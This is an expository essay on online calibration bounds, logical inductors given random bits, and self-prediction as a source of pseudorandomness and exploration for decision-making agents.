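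Researchers tried for more than two decades to lower the exponent below 2/3 before Dagan and colleagues succeeded by studying a game on a row of cells, which stand for ranges of probability. One player points to an empty cell, and the other puts a plus or a minus sign in it. Before placing the sign, the second player may remove any minus signs to the left of the cell and any plus signs to its right, and tries to have as few signs as possible left at the end. A plus sign marks a forecast that has been too low so far, and the forecaster can reduce that error by repeating it on a day when the true chance is lower than the forecast. Dagan and colleagues found a strategy that leaves few enough signs to bring the exponent below 2/3, but did not calculate by how much.

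Dai and Fishelson's *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (October 2026) gave the first explicit figure, an exponent of about 0.66294. If we ignore constant factors, this makes the error over a billion days about 7% lower than an exponent of 2/3 would. Dagan and colleagues also proved that no forecaster can guarantee an exponent below 0.54389, so a large gap remains between the best known method and this limit.

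Achieving the improved bounds takes a lot of computation. Like Hart's proof, the proofs by Dagan and colleagues and by Dai and Fishelson use the minimax theorem and provide no efficient algorithm. In July 2026 Zhang found the first polynomial-time algorithm that improves on T^(2/3), but its running time grows like T^(7/2) log T. A million forecasts would take around 10^22 steps, ignoring constants. Foster and Hart's method needs only a table of past errors and one random choice a day, so it would suit a bounded reasoner much better.

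For smoothed calibration, a simple deterministic method is close to the best possible. In *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining 2√T+1 Distance to Calibration*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) measure how far the forecasts are from a perfectly calibrated sequence, summing the differences over all days. They begin with a hypothetical forecaster that can choose between two neighbouring probabilities after seeing the outcome. It picks a lower probability that has not been too high so far and an upper one that has not been too low. It then uses the upper probability if the event happens and the lower one if it doesn't. Each new error offsets that probability's past error, so no probability's total error exceeds 1. With probabilities spaced 1/m apart, the total calibration error is at most m + 1.

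A real forecaster can't wait for the outcome, but it can work out the same two neighbours and announce either of them. Its forecast is then within 1/m of the imaginary forecaster's every day, which adds at most T/m to the distance. Choosing m = √T gives a total of at most 2√T + 1. Over 10,000 days, the total is at most 201, or about two percentage points a day.

An earlier paper, *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* (2024), left open whether a forecaster could do better here by randomising. It showed that when the outcomes are independent fair coin flips, a forecaster can achieve a distance from calibration that grows only like a power of log T, by adjusting its forecasts slightly to compensate for past errors. An adversary therefore has to do more than produce random outcomes to force a distance of order √T.

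In November 2026, Ji and Gu constructed such an adversary. When more events have happened than the forecasts predicted in total, it makes further events more likely than 1/2. To catch up, the forecaster has to announce probabilities above this raised chance, so its high forecasts become systematically too high. If the forecaster doesn't catch up, the surplus of events may drift up to √T/3. The adversary then makes the event happen every day, so the surplus can't shrink. It does the reverse when there is a deficit. Against this adversary, every forecaster has an expected error of at least a constant times √T, with or without coins. Random bits can therefore improve the guarantee for smoothed calibration by at most a constant factor.

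### More than two outcomes

The deterministic method takes little computation for yes-or-no events because halving an interval quickly finds the safe forecast. When an event has many possible outcomes, a forecast is a list of probabilities, and finding a safe list means finding a fixed point in a space with many dimensions. The randomised method can instead solve a linear program each day, which fast algorithms can do.

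*(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard* (Hazan and Kakade, 2012) shows that the difficulty is probably unavoidable. Suppose a deterministic algorithm for weak calibration with d outcomes achieved error ε^c at every precision ε, for some constant c > 0, in total time polynomial in d and 1/ε. Then a randomised program could solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time, which most experts think is impossible. PPAD is the class of problems that reduce efficiently to finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone.

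Hazan and Kakade's proof uses the forecaster to find an equilibrium. Each round, it forecasts the moves of both players, and each player makes a nearly best reply to the forecast for the other. The replies are smoothed, so that similar forecasts lead to similar play. If the forecasts are calibrated, they must usually be close to the play they lead to. The two players are then making nearly best replies to each other, which is an approximate equilibrium.

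Even a forecaster that flips coins can need an enormous number of rounds to achieve ordinary calibration when the number of outcomes, d, is large. According to *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (2025), earlier methods needed a number of rounds exponential in d to reach an average error of ε. *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (2025) reduced this to a power of d for any fixed ε, but the exponent grows like 1/ε², which is around 100 for an error of 10%, ignoring constants. The same paper proves that every method needs at least about d^(log(1/ε)) rounds, so the exponent must grow as ε shrinks. If the permitted error shrinks in proportion to 1/d, no forecaster can reach it in a polynomial number of rounds, even with unlimited coins and computing time.

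## How can a logical inductor be given random bits?

A defensive forecaster sets one price at a time and protects it against one sceptic. A logical inductor prices every sentence of a formal language at once and protects those prices against every betting strategy that an efficient program can carry out. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, defined these reasoners and proved that a program can implement one. Their program flips no coins, and their definition doesn't allow it to observe any. A small change to what the betting strategies can observe is enough to include coin flips.

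### Prices for sentences

*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) uses the 10^100th digit of π as an example. Most people would give each of the ten digits a probability of about 1/10, although the digit is not random. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this uncertainty, or uncertainty about whether a large number is prime, but a logical inductor can have both. It starts with rough probabilities and revises them each day as new proofs arrive.

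As in defensive forecasting, a logical inductor's probabilities are share prices, and a share in a true sentence is worth one dollar. If the inductor gives a sentence probability 0.4 one day, it has to buy or sell shares in that sentence at 40 cents that day, in whatever quantity the traders want.

The proofs come from a deductive process, a program that outputs a finite set of sentences D_n on each day n and never withdraws any. In the standard example, D_n contains every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

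A trader is a program that writes a list of orders each day. The number of shares in an order can depend on that day's and earlier prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale. One simple trader compares the prices of a sentence φ and its double negation, "not not φ". If φ is five cents cheaper, the trader buys 0.05 shares of φ and sells 0.05 shares of "not not φ". It doesn't need to estimate whether φ is true, because its strategy relies only on the fact that the two prices should be equal. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to write its orders for day n is at most some fixed power of n.

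Many sentences remain unsettled for a long time, and some forever, so we need a way to value a trader's shares in the meantime. We use every way of labelling all sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything in D_n true. This is the same weak truth-table check that Eisenstat's prior uses. Each labelling gives the trader's holdings a value. The trader exploits the reasoner if these values, over all days and all labellings still possible on each day, are bounded below but not above.

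Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 20, the trader has risked less than ten dollars before it arrives. From that day on, every purchase brings a guaranteed profit of 50 cents, so the trader exploits the reasoner.

A trader can also profit from sentences that PA never settles. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for five dollars in all. Once the deductive process outputs "φ or ψ", every remaining labelling makes at least one of them true, so the shares are worth at least ten dollars.

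A logical inductor is a reasoner that no efficient trader can exploit. Yuan compares this with the classical argument that a rational person should never accept bets that are certain to lose money overall. That standard is too strict for a reasoner that can't foresee all the consequences of its beliefs. Logical induction sets a weaker standard, under which an efficient bookmaker can win some money from the reasoner, but can't win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited amount.

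### How the algorithm sets its prices

On a given day, the number of shares a single trader would buy or sell depends continuously on the prices. Adding the number of shares ordered to each price, counting sales as negative, and cutting off the result at 0 and 1 gives a new set of prices. This rule is also continuous, so Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that it leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader can buy only shares that cost a full dollar and sell only shares priced at zero, so it can't gain from its trades, whatever turns out to be true.

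For example, let p be the price of φ and q the price of "not not φ". One trader thinks φ is worth 60 cents and orders 0.6 − p shares of it. The trader that compares the two sentences orders q − p shares of φ and p − q shares of "not not φ". Their combined orders are

φ: (0.6 − p) + (q − p),
not not φ: p − q.

The only fixed point is p = q = 0.6. The first trader placed no orders for "not not φ", but the second trader's orders give it the same estimate as φ.

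The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so the algorithm goes through all possible lists of rational prices until it finds one that is close enough. On day n, "close enough" means that the orders can't gain more than 2^−n dollars under any labelling. A program can check this because the orders mention only finitely many sentences. Over all days, the orders can gain at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar.

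This protects the reasoner against one trader, but there are infinitely many. Garrabrant and colleagues combine them into a single trader called a trading firm. They list every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit. A program doesn't trade on days when it exceeds its limit. The k-th trader on the list joins the firm on day k.

The firm must also prevent one reckless trader's losses from hiding another trader's success. It therefore runs a separate copy of each trader for each budget of b dollars (b = 1, 2, 3, ...). If a copy has three dollars left under some labelling that is still possible, and its orders could lose six dollars under that labelling, the firm halves the orders. The firm then multiplies the orders of the k-th trader's copy with budget b by 2^−(k+b), so that all the copies together can never lose more than two dollars.

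The algorithm sets its prices against the firm, so the firm never gains more than one dollar. If one copy gains G dollars before weighting, then

G/2^(k+b) − 2 ≤ 1,

so G is at most 3 × 2^(k+b). The tenth trader with a budget of one dollar, for instance, can never gain more than 6,144 dollars. A trader that exploited the reasoner would have a limited loss, so one of its copies would have a large enough budget to follow it exactly. That copy would gain without limit, which is impossible.

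None of these steps involves chance. The list of traders, the weights and the order of the search are all fixed, so two copies of the algorithm with the same deductive process produce the same prices every day. Garrabrant and colleagues mention a variation that does use chance. Instead of prices, its traders receive sentences randomly labelled true or false, with each sentence's price as its probability of being labelled true. The aim is a market that these traders almost surely don't exploit. The random labelling would take the place of continuity, as a random draw does in forecasting.

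### Facts that look random

Although the algorithm is deterministic, it learns to treat some mathematical facts as if they were random. The Ackermann function, Ack, grows so fast that its values soon become too large to write out. Consider the sentence "the digit of π at position Ack(n, n) is 7" for each n. PA eventually proves or disproves every one of these sentences, but usually long after day n. If no efficient method predicts these digits, the price of the n-th sentence on day n tends to 10 cents.

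The general theorem requires a precise version of "no efficient method predicts". Suppose a trader gives each sentence in a sequence a weight between 0 and 1. The weights must be efficient to calculate and add up to infinity, and they can depend continuously on the prices. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if the weighted fraction of true sentences tends to p for every such choice of weights. This means that no efficient selection finds a part of the sequence in which true sentences are more or less common. By the theorem, if the sequence is pseudorandom in this sense, each sentence is easy to write down, and PA proves or disproves each one, then the price of the n-th sentence on day n tends to p.

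To prove it, suppose the price is below p by some fixed margin on infinitely many days. A trader could buy shares on those days and profit on average, because about a fraction p of them would pay a dollar. But the shares may take an extremely long time to settle, so a trader that kept buying would accumulate unsettled shares, and its possible loss would have no limit. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore have the trader hold at most one unsettled share in total. Each day it spends a limited time checking whether its old shares have settled, and it buys again when they have. It may wait a very long time between purchases, but it still makes infinitely many, and its profit grows without limit.

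The theorem doesn't show that the digits of π are pseudorandom in this sense. If they follow a pattern that an efficient trader can use, the prices come to reflect the pattern instead.

### Why the definition excludes coin flips

With real coins, no such assumption is necessary. One can add new symbols c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on to the language, and flip a coin for each to decide whether c_n or its negation becomes an axiom. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the resulting sequence is almost surely pseudorandom, but that their definition doesn't permit these axioms. The axioms must be recursively enumerable, and the results of infinitely many flips almost surely aren't. They say that one could build a logical inductor with a source of randomness by adding one random bit a day, but leave this outside the scope of their paper.

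Another approach is to leave the new symbols unsettled and condition on the flips later. A logical inductor's price for any sentence converges to a limit, which is strictly between 0 and 1 if the theory neither proves nor refutes the sentence. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) points out that this makes it easy to condition on sentences that the reasoner has not yet seen proved or disproved. As in ordinary probability theory, the price of φ given ψ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ.

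This works for any finite number of flips, because a single sentence can state all the results. The conditional prices then form a logical inductor for PA with that sentence added. The theorem also covers infinite sequences of sentences if an efficient program can write them down, but coin flips don't meet this condition.

The limit prices of symbols that the reasoner never observes are at least a fixed fraction of the probabilities given by a universal semimeasure, an idealised predictor that does as well as any computable one, apart from a constant amount of error. The limit prices also give positive probability to the set of sequences that encode completions of PA, but a universal semimeasure does not. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that if it did, a program with coins could use it to draw a completion of PA with positive probability, which Jockusch and Soare's theorem rules out. A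 program cannot draw from a logical inductor's limit prices in the same way because it can only approximate them, as with the probabilities in Demski's procedure.

Suppose we ignore the definition and give the algorithm a new coin flip each day. It still runs, because on day n it needs only the sentences in D_n. However, the traders' only inputs are the day number and the prices, so they don't receive D_n. When the deductive process is a program, a trader can run that program itself, though slowly, but it can't recompute the coin flips.

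For example, suppose a sensor reports a new coin flip on every even-numbered day and repeats it three days later. Anyone who remembers the reports can predict half of them perfectly. A trader that sees only prices can do this only if the price of the earlier report has already moved to 0 or 1. The price eventually does, but the criterion doesn't guarantee that this happens within three days.

### Letting the traders see the flips

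We can solve this problem by giving the traders the announcements. We add a new predicate S to the language of PA, where S(n) means that the n-th bit is 1. On day n, the deductive process announces either S(n) or "not S(n)", along with that day's theorems. A trader writing its orders for day n receives everything announced up to day n − 1 as an additional input. Its orders still have to be continuous in the prices, but they can depend on the announcements in any way that it has time to compute.

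The definition of efficiency has to change slightly so that reading a long announcement doesn't disqualify a trader. A trader is now efficient if its running time is at most polynomial in n plus the total length of the announcements. Exploitation means the same as before, except that the possible labellings must agree with the bits that have appeared. The bits could also arrive in growing batches, with a hundred on one day and two hundred on the next. The traders only need to be shown the bits, because a program can work out all the other announcements.

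The proof that an unexploitable reasoner exists needs few changes. The fixed point argument doesn't use the deductive process. The budgets on day n depend only on announcements up to day n, which the algorithm has. The programs in the list of traders now take one more input, and their time limits depend on the length of that input as well as on n. The bound of 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars follows as before.

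This argument does not require the bits to be random, or even independent of the prices. The guarantee therefore holds for every sequence of bits, including one chosen by an opponent who sees each day's prices first. The reasoner is still a deterministic program f(x, r), with the bits as the input r. Its prices can be computed from the bits so far, but no longer in advance.

The bits could also come from a camera. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest reserving some of the basic sentences for the pixels of a webcam and the others for arithmetic, so that one reasoner learns about both. The algorithm does not distinguish between the two kinds of sentence. As they describe it, it receives only a series of reports such as "number 8,517 is false" and has to find the patterns in them itself.

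### The price of a fair coin

If the bits are independent flips of a fair coin, the price of tomorrow's flip tends to 50 cents with probability 1. Garrabrant and colleagues don't cover this case, but we can adapt their argument about pseudorandom sequences to prove the result.

We have to use tomorrow's flip because the algorithm uses the announcements of day n when it sets the budgets for day n, so that day's prices can depend on the n-th flip. A trader who bought S(n) because its price was low might find that the price was low only because the coin had landed tails. The price of S(n + 1) on day n can't depend on flip n + 1, because that flip hasn't happened yet.

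Suppose the price of tomorrow's flip is 40 cents or less on infinitely many days, and a trader buys one share on each of these days. The trader gains at least 60 cents if the coin lands heads and loses at most 40 cents if it lands tails. Each purchase therefore has an expected profit of at least ten cents, no matter how the price depends on earlier flips. After 1,000 purchases at 40 cents, the expected profit is 100 dollars, with a standard deviation of about 16 dollars. By the law of large numbers, the profit grows without limit with probability 1.

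The trader's losses are also bounded, because a running total that tends to infinity must have a lowest point. The chance that the trader is ever ten dollars behind is less than 1 in 3,000. The trader therefore almost surely exploits the reasoner. Since the algorithm prevents any efficient trader from doing that, with probability one the price is 40 cents or less on only finitely many days.

Two details remain:

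- The trader's orders must be continuous. It can buy a full share at 40 cents or less and none at 45 cents or more, and reduce its order steadily in between. Each share still brings at least five cents on average.
- No single budget is enough for every sequence of flips, because a very unlucky start can cost any amount. The firm has a copy of the trader for every budget, however, and one of them is large enough for the sequence that actually occurs.

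The same argument works for 49 cents, 49.9 cents and so on, and for prices above 50 cents if the trader sells shares instead of buying them. Each of these cases has probability zero, and there are only countably many, so the probability that any of them occurs is also zero. The price of tomorrow's flip therefore converges to 50 cents with probability 1.

The trader in this argument never looks at the flips, so for a fair coin we could have kept the original traders and given the flips only to the algorithm. Giving traders the flips matters when the bits contain a pattern. With the sensor that repeats each flip after three days, a trader can look up the earlier flip and buy or sell accordingly. It makes a guaranteed profit whenever the price is wrong by a fixed margin, so the price of each repeated bit tends to the correct value, 0 or 1. The prices of the new flips still tend to 50 cents.

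The reasoner doesn't know that the coin is fair. If the coin landed heads every time, a trader that always bought heads would make money until the price approached one dollar. A fair coin has probability zero of landing heads forever, but after a long run of heads the reasoner may well expect more.

All these results concern the limit, and the proof gives very weak guarantees at any finite time. Suppose the coin trader is hundredth on the list and needs a budget of ten dollars. The bound allows it to gain 3 × 2^110 dollars, or about 4 × 10^33. With the price at 40 cents, the trader gains an average of ten cents a flip, so the price could stay there for around 4 × 10^34 flips without violating the bound. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor remains one if we change its prices in any way on finitely many days. A reasoner that is told the coin is fair can announce 50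 cents from the first day.

### Forecasting random observations without logic

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) applies the same market method to observations that are random from the start. A forecaster announces a probability distribution over all infinite sequences of observations, instead of pricing sentences. Gamblers see the past observations and forecasts, and place bets that are fair according to the current forecast. Kosoy proves that for any list of gamblers, there is a forecaster from which none of them can win an infinite amount with a finite budget.

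The purpose is to learn regularities in an environment that is too complicated to predict in full. An incomplete model describes some features of the observations and leaves the rest open. For example, it might specify that every second bit repeats the bit before it, but leave the other bits open. Formally, an incomplete model is a set of probability distributions that contains every mixture of its members. Another incomplete model, for observations that can be 0, 1 or 2, requires each value to have a probability of at least 0.1. This is true of any process seen through a sensor that replaces the real reading with a uniformly random one 30% of the time.

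Kosoy's main theorem provides a single forecaster for a whole list of incomplete models. If the true distribution belongs to a model on the list, then with probability 1 the forecasts converge to agreement with that model. This holds even if the rest of the environment is hostile and reacts to the forecasts. For example, if the even-numbered observations are fair coin flips, and the list includes a model that specifies this, the forecasts for those flips approach 1/2 whatever the odd-numbered observations are.

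Kosoy names random observations as one of the differences between this forecaster and a logical inductor. The theorem also covers forecasts of the more distant future, whereas the argument about the fair coin concerned only the next flip. But Kosoy's forecaster isn't designed to predict theorems, and the proof shows that suitable forecasts exist without giving a program that finds them. A logical inductor that receives random bits is a program, and it continues to price sentences of arithmetic while it learns about the coin, but it is safe only against efficient traders.

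### What the flips cannot prove

Once the deductive process announces coin flips, the reasoner has infinitely many facts that PA doesn't prove. None of them helps it prove a new sentence of arithmetic, meaning one that doesn't mention S.

Suppose someone proves such a sentence φ from PA and the results of the first ten flips, of which only flips 3, 4 and 9 landed heads. We can turn this into a proof of φ in PA alone by replacing "S(x)" with "x = 3 or x = 4 or x = 9" throughout. S(3) becomes "3 = 3 or 3 = 4 or 3 = 9", and "not S(5)" becomes the claim that 5 is none of these three numbers. PA proves both. Any use of induction for a property involving S becomes ordinary induction in PA.

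The same replacement works for any finite number of flips, and a proof can use only finitely many. Any finite list of flips fits every model of PA, meaning every structure in which the axioms of PA hold. The result has no exceptions. By contrast, an incompressibility axiom is a sentence of arithmetic, and it nearly always adds something to PA.

The flips therefore have no effect on the limit prices of sentences that PA proves or refutes, which are always 1 and 0 respectively. They may affect the limit price of a sentence that PA leaves open, such as the statement that PA is consistent. Some traders on the list buy shares in that sentence if the first flip lands heads and sell them if it lands tails, and the inductor has to take their orders into account when it sets prices. The limit price could depend on the first flip, even though the flip is no evidence about whether PA is consistent.

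However, the reasoner can become confident of a fact about the flips without proving it. Let x be the string formed by 100,000 flips, and consider the sentence "C(x) ≥ 99,980", which PA probably can't prove. PA does prove the counting bound, and the limit prices of an ordinary logical inductor for PA that doesn't see the flips obey the laws of probability. So if we take the limit probability that each string has complexity below 99,980 and add these up over all 2^100,000 strings, the total is less than 2^99,980. The average per string is therefore below 2^−20, about one in a million.

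Since the flips choose x independently of these prices, they are unlikely to produce a string whose price is far from the average. With a probability of more than 99.9%, the logical inductor eventually becomes at least 99.9% confident that C(x) ≥ 99,980. If someone later finds a short program for x, the inductor's price for C(x) ≥ 99,980 falls to zero, whereas Lipton's axiom would have made the theory inconsistent.

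This argument doesn't apply to a logical inductor that is given the flips, because its prices can depend on x. To be sure of the guarantee, a reasoner would have to run a second logical inductor that isn't given the flips.

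## Can a deterministic reasoner make its own randomness?

A logical inductor that receives coin flips depends on an outside source. Without one, it can still treat remote digits of π as random, but only if no efficient method predicts them. A deterministic reasoner can avoid relying on that condition by producing facts that it cannot predict correctly.

### Doing the opposite of a prediction

In a 2020 talk, Garrabrant described a program that predicts its own output and then does the opposite. On day n, the program looks up the probability a logical inductor gives to it outputting "left" that day. If that probability is below 1/2, it outputs "left", and otherwise it outputs "right". The program uses no random bits, so its output is a mathematical fact, and the inductor can assign a probability to the sentence "the program outputs left on day n" like any other.

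The bridge in the traffic example worked the same way, with a jam exactly when the forecast was below 50%. Here the program consults a forecast about itself.

The price must tend to 50 cents. If it were 45 cents or less on infinitely many days, the program would output "left" on all of them, and a share would pay a dollar each time. A trader that bought at these prices, holding at most one unsettled share at a time, would risk less than 50 cents while its profit grew without limit. No efficient trader can do this to a logical inductor. The same argument, with selling in place of buying, shows that the price can't be 55 cents or more on infinitely many days, and it works for any other margin. This trader would win every bet, whereas the corresponding trader betting on a real coin would profit only on average.

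A different threshold gives a biased coin. If the program outputs "left" whenever the price is below 80 cents, the price tends to 80 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for every rational threshold between 0 and 1. They compare it to being asked by a friend with a precise brain scanner how likely you think it is that, at ten o'clock tomorrow, your confidence in this very claim will be below 80%. Being sure of the claim makes it false, because your confidence is then above 80%, and doubting it makes it true. Your confidence can only settle so close to 80% that you can't tell which side of it the scanner will show.

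The market reaches the same position. The price is very slightly below 80 cents on some days and very slightly above it on others. Traders' orders must depend continuously on the price, so they can't react to such small differences, but the program can.

### Long runs of one output

The price converges, but the proportion of "left" outputs may not. With a threshold of 1/2, the proportion comes arbitrarily close to 1/2 infinitely often, and the same is true on any set of days that is easy to compute. Between those times, it can move far from 1/2. Garrabrant accepts that the program might output "left" every day from day 10^10 to day 10^100, after which no more than about one output in 10^90 would have been "right". A hospital that used one output a day to assign patients to treatments could give every patient the same treatment for centuries.

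Traders may be unable to profit from such a run because they learn the outputs too late. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in a cluster are all true if a certain very remote digit of π is even and all false if it is odd, and the cluster may be over before anyone knows the digit. A reasoner that can't calculate these digits should price each sentence at 50 cents, even if the next billion all turn out to be true.

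The problem disappears on days that are far enough apart. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a program can work out each result before the inductor has to price the next one, the average difference between prices and results tends to zero. The proportion of "left" on such days therefore tends to 1/2. It also tends to 1/2 among the days just after a "left", if there are infinitely many, because a program can pick those out in time. Someone who needs outputs that resemble independent flips can use only these days, though the gaps between them may be enormous.

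### Trying what one would otherwise never do

Garrabrant mainly uses self-prediction for exploration. Suppose an agent plays a daily game in which going left always wins and going right wins half the time. It uses the inductor to estimate its chance of winning given each choice, then picks the choice with the higher estimate.

This agent may go right for ever. It estimates its chance of winning if it goes left by dividing the price of "it goes left and wins" by the price of "it goes left". If it never goes left, both prices tend to zero, and their ratio can stay at any value, including zero. Traders who bet that going left would lose are never proved wrong, because their bets are void whenever the agent goes right. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a simpler case, in which an agent's payoff is the number it outputs, either 5 or 10. Even there, a logical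 inductor's guarantees do not ensure that the agent learns to output 10.

Garrabrant's remedy adds a rule with a small threshold ε, say 1%:

- If the price of "the agent goes left" is below 1 cent, it goes left.
- If the price of "the agent goes right" is below 1 cent, it goes right.
- Otherwise, it makes the choice with the higher predicted chance of winning.

The agent can no longer settle into always going right. If it did, the price of "the agent goes left" would fall below 1 cent, and the agent would go left. It would then win, and the traders who had bet that it wouldn't would lose money. Since this happens infinitely often, no trader can afford to make going left look bad for ever.

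Once the predictions are accurate, the agent goes left except when the rule makes it explore. The rule then acts as a biased coin with a threshold of 1 cent, so the price of "the agent goes right" tends to 1 cent. When an audience member objected to forcing accurate beliefs this way, Garrabrant agreed the rule was awful but said it seemed the best fix available.

Another of Garrabrant's agents asks what it probably did, given that it won, and then copies that distribution. If it is equally likely to go left or right, its chance of having gone left, given a win, is 2/3. Copying that figure raises the next one to 4/5, then 8/9, with the odds doubling each time. It might seem that the agent would have to go through these steps gradually. But the inductor's prediction has to match what the agent does with it, and a probability q of going left reproduces itself only if

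q = 2q/(1 + q),

which holds for q = 0 and q = 1. Exploration excludes 0, so this agent ends up going left with probability 1 − ε, like the previous one.

### Exploring less and less

If ε is fixed at 1%, the agent goes right once every 100 days on average and so loses about half a percent of its games, however much it learns. It would do better if ε shrank over time, but if ε is 2^−n on day n, the values add up to only 1. The agent may then explore only a few times, and a rich trader can survive the losses. A threshold of 1/n looks safer, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

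Garrabrant showed that 1/n fails too, as does any other threshold that tends to zero and is quick to compute. The thresholds may add up to infinity over all days but to very little over a sparse set of days, such as days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Three traders can keep the agent from ever going left on those days:

- A trader with most of the money in the market bets that the agent will lose if it goes left. The agent never does, so these bets are void and cost nothing.
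- A trader who blocks exploration buys shares of "the agent goes left" until their price is just above 1/n. These shares turn out to be worthless, but they cost only about 10 cents each on day 10, 1 cent on day 100, and so on. Buying one each time costs about 11 cents in total.
- A trader who supports going right keeps the predicted chance of winning that way just above zero, so that it looks better than going left. At such low prices, this trader also risks only a limited amount.

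If ε stayed at 1%, the trader who blocks exploration would lose a cent per share on each of these days and eventually run out of money. For any other threshold that is quick to compute, the traders can use the first day when the threshold is below 1/10, the first when it is below 1/100, and so on.

*Density Zero Exploration* fixes this by making the agent explore often enough on every efficiently computable set of days, an idea it credits to Garrabrant. Each such set X gets a positive weight p(X), and the weights add up to 1. On the k-th day in X, the set contributes p(X)/k to the probability of exploring, and the agent adds up the contributions of all the sets that contain that day.

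Over all the days in X, the contributions come to at least

p(X) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …),

which is infinite however small p(X) is. Yet the probability of exploring on day n still tends to zero. Each set's contribution shrinks as its days go by, and the sets that have only just begun to contribute have very little weight between them. If the powers of ten have a weight of 1/1,000, for example, the agent explores on day 10^100 with a probability of at least 1 in 100,000. With a threshold of 1/n, the figure would be 1 in 10^100. The new threshold is computable, but no efficient trader can compute it, since otherwise the traders could again find a sparse set of days on which it adds up to very little.

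The remaining step is to show that the agent explores infinitely often on each set. If it didn't, a trader could keep selling shares of "the agent explores today", each for a small but certain profit, and these profits would add up to infinity. But *A Difficulty with Density Zero Exploration* points out that this argument can fail if the trader has to wait a long time to learn whether the agent explored. A trader that keeps selling may build up unlimited possible debts, while one that waits for each result may sell too rarely to make an unlimited profit. A later note on the same page resolves this by assuming an efficiently computable limit on the wait. Each result then arrives before the next sale on some sparser set of days, and the agent explores infinitely often on that set.

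### When exploring is dangerous

All of this assumes that the agent can recover from a bad choice. *Density Zero Exploration* acknowledges that an agent that tries every action infinitely often will also try any action that destroys everything it values. The essay *Musings on Exploration* considers this a decisive objection to exploration rules, citing flying downward close to the ground and overwriting one's own source code with random bits as examples. It argues that an agent should explore only when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by exploring, and predicts that an agent able to modify itself would delete its exploration rule. A commenter doubted this prediction, since an agent might recognise that it needs the rule to reason about its alternatives.

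The essay also notes that estimates for rare actions are unreliable even if the agent sometimes takes them. Suppose the price of "the agent goes left" is 1 cent, and the price of "it goes left and wins" is half a cent too low. The predicted chance of winning after going left is the second price divided by the first, so the half-cent error makes it 50 percentage points too low.

The essay gives less weight to another objection, Troll Bridge. An agent gets 0.5 for staying on its side of a bridge and 1 for crossing, but a troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent's exploration rule makes it cross, and the agent then gets 0. An agent that crosses only to explore sees the bridge blow up every time and learns never to cross. The essay argues that similar trolls can defeat most methods of exploration. The troll interferes with exactly the trials that would show what crossing normally does, like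 someone who sabotages an experiment only for the patients chosen at random. This reply seems fair. Irreversible actions are a more serious objection because they are common and don't depend on an adversary.

### Choices that a predictor cannot foresee

In 2016, Kosoy developed a related method for optimal predictors. An optimal predictor is an efficient program whose average squared error is at most negligibly higher than that of any other efficient program. An agent can use one to estimate the consequences of each of its possible actions, but only if the predictor can't predict too well which action the agent will take.

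Suppose the agent can go left or right, with probabilities p_L and p_R that may differ from one possible case to another. Kosoy's method looks for the two values u_L and u_R that make

p_L u_L + p_R u_R

as close as possible to the agent's payoff, in average squared error. These are the estimated values of going left and going right. If the predictor is certain that the agent will go left, then p_L = 1 and p_R = 0. The value u_R drops out of the formula, so going right could be worth anything. This is the same problem as dividing by a price of zero.

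An ordinary coin doesn't solve the problem. If the agent always flips a fair coin, then p_L and p_R are 1/2 in every case. If its average payoff is 6, the formula requires only that u_L and u_R average 6, so they could be 10 and 2 or 6 and 6. The method can separate the two values only if the agent's probabilities vary between cases. For example, the agent could make a definite choice in each case that the predictor can't work out.

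Kosoy's construction uses a function h that gives each decision problem a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each action. Suppose the agent should go left with probability 1/2, straight on with probability 1/4 and right with probability 1/4. It goes left if the first number is at most 1/2. Otherwise it checks the second number and goes straight on if that is at most 1/2, because going straight on has half of the remaining probability. If both numbers are above 1/2, it goes right.

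The construction assumes that h is pseudorandom, which roughly means that no efficient program can select problems for which its values look noticeably different from uniformly random numbers. Kosoy proves that if the problems are varied enough, a function whose values are drawn at random is pseudorandom with probability 1. So suitable functions exist, but a deterministic agent would also need a program that computes one, which the proof doesn't provide.

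Given such a function, Kosoy proves that the predictor's uncertainty about the agent can't become too small. The equations for the values of the actions form a matrix, whose lowest eigenvalue measures how far they are from having more than one solution. If there are n actions and each has probability at least ζ, this eigenvalue is at least

ζ^n / (n(n + 1)),

apart from a small average error. With two actions and a minimum probability of 10%, the bound is 0.01/6, or 1/600. The equations then have a single solution, but solving them can magnify errors in the predictor's estimates up to 600-fold. Rare actions are therefore hard to evaluate by this method too.

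### Unpredictable to whom?

Both methods produce choices that are unpredictable only to reasoners with limited computing time. A program that plays rock-paper-scissors by self-prediction will lose every round to an opponent who knows its code and has time to run it before moving.

Two logical inductors can differ in the same way. The average of two logical inductors that see the same theorems is not always a logical inductor, which answers a question Eisenstat asked. The counterexample uses self-prediction.

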